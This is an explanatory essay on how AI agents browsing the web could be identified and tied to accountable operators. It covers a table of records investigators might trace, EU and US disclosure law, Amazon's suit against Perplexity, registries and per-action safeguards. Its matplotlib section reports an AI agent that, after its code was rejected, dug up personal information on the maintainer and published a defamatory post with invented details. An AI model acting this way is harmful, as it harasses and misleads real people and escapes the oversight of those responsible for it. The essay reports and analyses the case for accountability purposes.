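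Some automated visitors have a good reason not to identify themselves. Gillmor's example was a bot run by Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, to see the prices a shop shows anonymous visitors. If the bot had to sign its requests, the shop could show it different prices. Eric Rescorla argued that the group should protect anonymous browsing and concentrate on bots that generate too much traffic, whoever runs them. A site can control traffic by limiting requests, without identifying anyone, but this does not help it decide whether to accept an order for a phone.

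Cloudflare wants identifiers to do more than control access. Its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) announces a coalition to develop ways of identifying agents and the users behind them. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports the central principle, that users and websites should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when an agent acts between them. The coalition plans to take its work to standards bodies, but Cloudflare has not named the members. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest because it sells the tools websites would use to check and control agents.

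The principle requires an identifier to do much more than make an agent recognizable. A shop can block an agent's signature to prevent further bad orders, but it still has to find someone to pay for the one already placed. The address where an operator publishes its key may belong to a well-known company or to someone who registered it last week under a false name.

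## 2024 to 2026: tying an agent to someone who answers for it

Suppose a customer tells an agent to book a trip for under $1,000, and it books one for $1,400. The customer, the company that runs the agent, the company that made the model and the travel site may each think somebody else should pay. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, considers disputes like this perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. To settle one, somebody has to find out which parties were involved, what authority they gave the agent and what it did. The records needed to establish this are held by different parties, and sometimes nobody keeps them.

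### Who holds which record

An investigator who starts from something an agent did may have to follow up to six links.

| Link | Who may hold a record | Why it may lead nowhere |
|---|---|---|
| Instance: the agent as it ran for one user | Whoever runs the software | There may be no logs, or the operator may alter them |
| Account that the agent used | The platform or shop | It may contain only an email address |
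| Operator | A registry, if one exists | Anyone can run free software without registering |
| User who gave the task | The operator | The user may have given a false name |
| Developer of the model | The developer, from requests and payments | The model may run on the operator's own computer |
| Host: the computer the agent ran on | A hosting company or internet provider | A relay may hide the computer's address |

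OpenAI fills several of these roles for ChatGPT Agent. It makes the model, runs the agent and provides the virtual computer the agent works on, so it can probably connect an order to a customer without asking anyone else. Three companies share the roles in Breeze, HubSpot's product for building business agents. HubSpot provides the platform, OpenAI provides the models, and a business customer configures the agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that neither HubSpot nor the business customer fully controls the other's part or can see into it.

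Users can't always reconstruct what an agent did either. Of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' index, ten give users a detailed trace of the agent's actions. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. The companies may keep fuller logs, but the user would have to ask for them.

An investigation can survive a missing record, because a platform's email address, a model developer's payment records and a host's bills are separate routes to the same person. If each had a 50% chance of leading to a real name, independently of the others, at least one would succeed

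1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, since an operator who gives one company a false name will probably give it to all three. The investigator also needs the power to demand the records, which a private person usually lacks without going to court.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had submitted a code change that Shambaugh rejected because matplotlib requires a person who can show that they understand any new code. As Shambaugh describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then looked through his past contributions, searched the web for personal information and wrote the post, which accused him of prejudice and insecurity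 and included invented details. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

The agent was easy to detect. It described itself as an AI, and Willison (2026), in a post also called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, noticed that its GitHub profile had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which is typical of agents that use the software OpenClaw. It was also easy to identify, since it kept posting from the same account, but nobody outside knew who ran it.

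Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is in theory responsible for it, but that in practice it is impossible to find out whose computer it runs on. People can run OpenClaw on their own machines without telling anyone who they are. No company could switch off all these agents, because the software was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

Shambaugh therefore asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. Anyone could have claimed to be the operator, so in a later post he asked for proof. The person had to send him a unique key and then publish the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove control of the account without revealing a name, much as a signed request proves control of a signing key.

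Meanwhile a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to reconstruct the agent's schedule from GitHub's activity data. The agent had worked from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, 59 hours without a long break, and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, since few people post at regular intervals for two and a half days. But somebody could still have sent the agent an instruction shortly before it published the attack.

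### What the operator disclosed

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh published the operator's account of how it worked.

The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts, so that it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. The operator had told it to schedule its own work, find bugs, submit fixes and blog about them. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the operator told the agent to act more professionally. They kept it running for six more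 days and did not explain why.

The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This made the behaviour harder to notice, but it may have made the operator easier to find, because if they paid for the models, more companies had a record of them.

The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down, but none to harm anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator said they didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. An operator who doesn't keep every version of such a file may therefore be unable to say what instructions their agent was following on a particular day.

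Shambaugh considered three explanations and put rough odds on them:

- The agent wrote and published the attack without anyone directing or approving it (75%).
- The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it (20%).
- A person wrote the post, or prompted a chatbot for it, and pretended to be an agent (5%).

The operator denied directing the attack, but nobody could check this against a log of their messages to the agent. The denial was also unclear, because it includes the words "I did tell it what to say", probably a slip for "did not". The odds seem reasonable, but they depend partly on the word of an anonymous person with a motive to play down their involvement.

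Shambaugh argues that for most people it doesn't matter exactly how autonomous an agent is, because easy, untraceable harassment is now possible either way. The argument is right about the danger, but autonomy could still matter for legal blame, since ordering an attack is a different fault from failing to supervise an agent.

The operator's name never became public. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location but didn't share them, to avoid a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. The outcome depended on the operator's cooperation. A court might have identified the operator by ordering GitHub and the model companies to hand over their records, so "impossible" is probably too strong for this case. It may be close to accurate for an agent that runs a freely available model on a home computer and connects through a relay.

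### An agent that nobody meant to be online

Most schemes for identifying agents assume that somebody sends an agent onto the web on purpose and can give it an ID, a key or a customer's permission beforehand. A model that gets online by accident may have none of these. Suppose a company is testing a new model that is supposed to have no internet access, and a mistake in the setup lets it get online. The company knows it is the operator, because it made the model and is running it, but a website the model visited might never learn what the visitor was unless the company told it.

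Preventing such visits depends mostly on controls where the model runs, such as cutting the test computers off from the internet and being able to stop the model quickly.

### What the law requires agents to disclose

Staufer and colleagues found no default disclosure for 21 of 30 agent products. Some of the 21 may disclose more than this suggests, because the count covers only what companies had publicly documented by the end of 2025. Every company had four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. Platforms for building business agents generally left disclosure to the business that deployed the agent.

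The EU's AI Act now makes some disclosure compulsory. Under Article 50, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The companies must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can recognise. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add these marks, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed on 2 December 2026. The delay does not apply to the duty to inform people.

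Article 50 gives a shop limited help. An agent that fills a shopping basket interacts with a website, which may not count as interacting with a person. Where the duty does apply, a notice that the visitor is an AI is enough, and it doesn't have to name anyone. MJ Rathbun voluntarily disclosed that it was an AI, and Shambaugh still couldn't find the operator. The article also requires some deployers of AI to disclose deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest, but the act doesn't count people acting in a purely personal capacity as deployers, so a hobbyist running an agent might not have that duty.

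Newer US state laws mostly concern businesses whose software talks to consumers. In Utah, a business must disclose its use of generative AI in a consumer transaction if the customer clearly asks. Maine requires notice when a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, and California has had a similar rule for companion chatbots since January 2026. With a shopping agent, the consumer sends the software and the business wants to know what it is dealing with.

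Another California law, AB 316, has since January 2026 barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. If the law applied to a case like Shambaugh's, the operator could not simply blame the agent, but the person suing would still have to find the operator.

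### Amazon against Perplexity

In Amazon's suit against Perplexity, the agent's maker was known, and the dispute was over who was legally responsible for the agent's visits. Before Perplexity released Comet, its browser with an AI assistant, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant send a name that would let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity.

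On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary of the decision, sets out the court's reasoning on the federal law:

1. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person.
2. Comet's assistant is a tool, however advanced it may be.
3. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.
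4. It is therefore the user who accesses Amazon's computers, and Perplexity does not.

The court added that a broader reading could expose users to criminal liability simply for using such a browser. It also stressed that it was not setting general rules for agents. A different technical design, such as an agent that contacts Amazon from its company's own servers, might lead to a different result.

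If other courts follow this reasoning, companies will have a legal reason to run agents inside the user's browser, where they are hardest for websites to recognise.

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The decision concerned only the injunction, so the case continued.

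Amazon has since relied more on contract law. The appeals court had noted that its ruling didn't stop Amazon from enforcing its terms of service, and an earlier case shows that such claims can succeed. The data company hiQ won a ruling under the hacking law over its collection of public LinkedIn profiles, but a lower court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

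*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, so Amazon must have recognised the agent in some other way. The article also reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

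People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon has each customer's name and payment details, so customers are the easiest party to hold to a contract. But Meta, not the customer, decided whether Muse would identify itself, and a customer may not even know that it doesn't.

### Checking operators and keeping a register

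Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make operators liable, let people trace who owns an agent, and require platforms to enforce all this. Chan and colleagues compare such a system to licence plates. Plates work partly because almost every car on a public road needs one and the police can stop a car without one, whereas someone who downloads OpenClaw needs nothing comparable.

A model developer could verify customers before selling access to a model, a hosting company before renting out a server, and a platform before allowing an automated account. Operators can avoid the first check by using a freely available model, the second by running it at home, and the third by telling the platform that a person runs the account. To catch that false claim, the platform would again have to rely on detection, which produces false positives.

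A registry would add little in cases like Amazon's, where the companies were already well known. It would be more useful for finding small or unknown operators, but those with something to hide could stay out or register under someone else's name. Even a registry of 95% of all agents could therefore miss most of the harmful ones. The registered names would also be only as reliable as the checks behind them. Moltbook, for example, linked its agents to X accounts but accepted accounts whose owners nobody had verified.

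One compromise would be to require registration only from businesses and public bodies, and to release the name behind a personal agent only by court order. That would protect most private users, but it would also exempt MJ Rathbun's operator from registration, since the operator seems to have been a private individual.

### Limiting the act instead

Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, starts from the assumption that many agents will never declare themselves. It proposes two sets of precautions. The first applies to agents that arrive with evidence of who runs them and what their user allowed. Before doing anything consequential for such an agent, a service would:

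1. check the operator's signature;
2. check that the user's permission covers this exact action and that it hasn't expired or been cancelled;
3. apply its own limits, such as a spending cap, and ask the user to confirm anything unusual or irreversible.

If all three checks pass, the service carries out the request and sends the user a receipt. Otherwise it refuses and gives a reason.

The second set of precautions applies whether a person or an agent is acting. Loosemore recommends treating a valid login as evidence that somebody controls the account, but not that a person is at the keyboard. Limits, confirmation, receipts and a way to undo mistakes can protect the customer even if the service can't tell which is acting.

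This avoids much of the harm from false positives. Suppose 4% of a shop's 99,000 human visitors place an order large enough to need confirmation, and 2% of those give up when asked. The shop loses about 79 large orders. If it instead blocked everyone flagged by a detector with a false-positive rate of 10%, it would lose about 396 large orders and all the smaller ones from the same people. (The shares are invented, and a shop that asked for confirmation too often would lose more.)

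Customer confirmation works only if the agent can't give it itself. An agent with access to its user's email could enter a code sent there, and the agent that visited the telephone company had completed multi-factor authentication. A service would need a step that the agent can't complete, such as a fingerprint check on the customer's phone. Even then, people who receive many requests may approve them without reading them.

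Receipts help with attribution as well as with mistakes. A customer who sees an unexpected order within minutes can cancel it and check what the agent did while the logs still exist. If the service records what the customer allowed and what the agent requested, both sides can compare them in a dispute. In the trip example, a recorded limit of $1,000 and a request for $1,400 would show that the site should have refused the booking. Without a recorded limit, the site could reasonably answer that it sold what the customer's agent ordered.

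Loosemore points to early payment schemes that combine signed instructions, restricted means of payment and records, but doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing. A purchase is usually easy to undo, but a withdrawn benefits claim might cost somebody a month's rent before anyone notices.

Limits on single actions also do little to control the total number of actions. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Each objection might have passed every check, since people were using AI to exercise a right they already had, but the municipality still had to process five times as many.

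The approach also protects the user and the service better than it protects other people. Matplotlib had a limit of this kind. It required a person who understood the code being submitted, and this kept the agent's code out of the library. But the agent published its attack on its own blog, which Shambaugh did not control. A receipt would have gone to an operator who said they hadn't read the post before it appeared.

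### Privacy, gatekeeping and the cost of compliance

Records that link an act to a person can also reveal a great deal about people who have done nothing wrong. Flanagan gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Ordinary browsing data might show visits to several airlines, while the agent's instructions would show the illness, the budget and the interview. If several services received the same identifier, they could combine what each had learned about the user.

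Flanagan's main answer is to separate authority from identity. An airline may need proof that an agent can spend up to $400, and it needs a name for the ticket, but it doesn't need to know why the customer is travelling. For some other purchases, the seller doesn't need a name either. Giving each site a different code for the same customer would make it harder for services to compare their records. But someone has to be able to link a code to a person if a dispute requires it, and whoever can do that holds the information that worries privacy advocates. Requiring a court order to make that link limits this risk, but much less where courts are not independent.

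Declaring an agent also lets a website exclude it. Amazon told reporters that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Flanagan notes that some business models are threatened by an agent that compares prices and buys exactly what its user wants without the user seeing an advertisement. A large shop could therefore use an identifier introduced for accountability to keep out competition.

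Civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity in the appeal through *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Mozilla joined the second brief. The ACLU and its partners urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. The court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

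Amazon replies that companies which buy from other businesses on a customer's behalf should do so openly and accept a refusal. It compares agents with food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and with travel agencies that sell airline tickets. The comparison is fair for a service that takes over part of the sale, but it fits less well when customers are logged in to their own accounts and the software only clicks for them, which is closer to how the appeals court saw Comet. Lawmakers could require agents to identify themselves while limiting the grounds on which a dominant shop may refuse them. Perplexity had no such protection, so its refusal to identify its assistant made commercial sense.

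Most of the burden also falls on honest operators. Under Loosemore's scheme, a declared agent has to pass checks on its signature and its user's permission, while one that poses as its user faces only the limits that apply to everyone. A small developer would have to manage keys and permissions, and could lose a sale whenever one expired. Services could offset this by offering declared agents benefits such as higher spending limits or fewer confirmations. They would have to be careful, because a hijacked agent can also carry a valid permission.

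Anonymity shielded the operator from the consequences in the matplotlib case, but it also had some value. Shambaugh offered it because he wanted to know how the agent had come to attack him, and most of what he learned about its instructions came from someone who never gave a name. An operator listed in a public register might have supervised the agent more closely from the start, but might also have deleted the files and said nothing after the attack.
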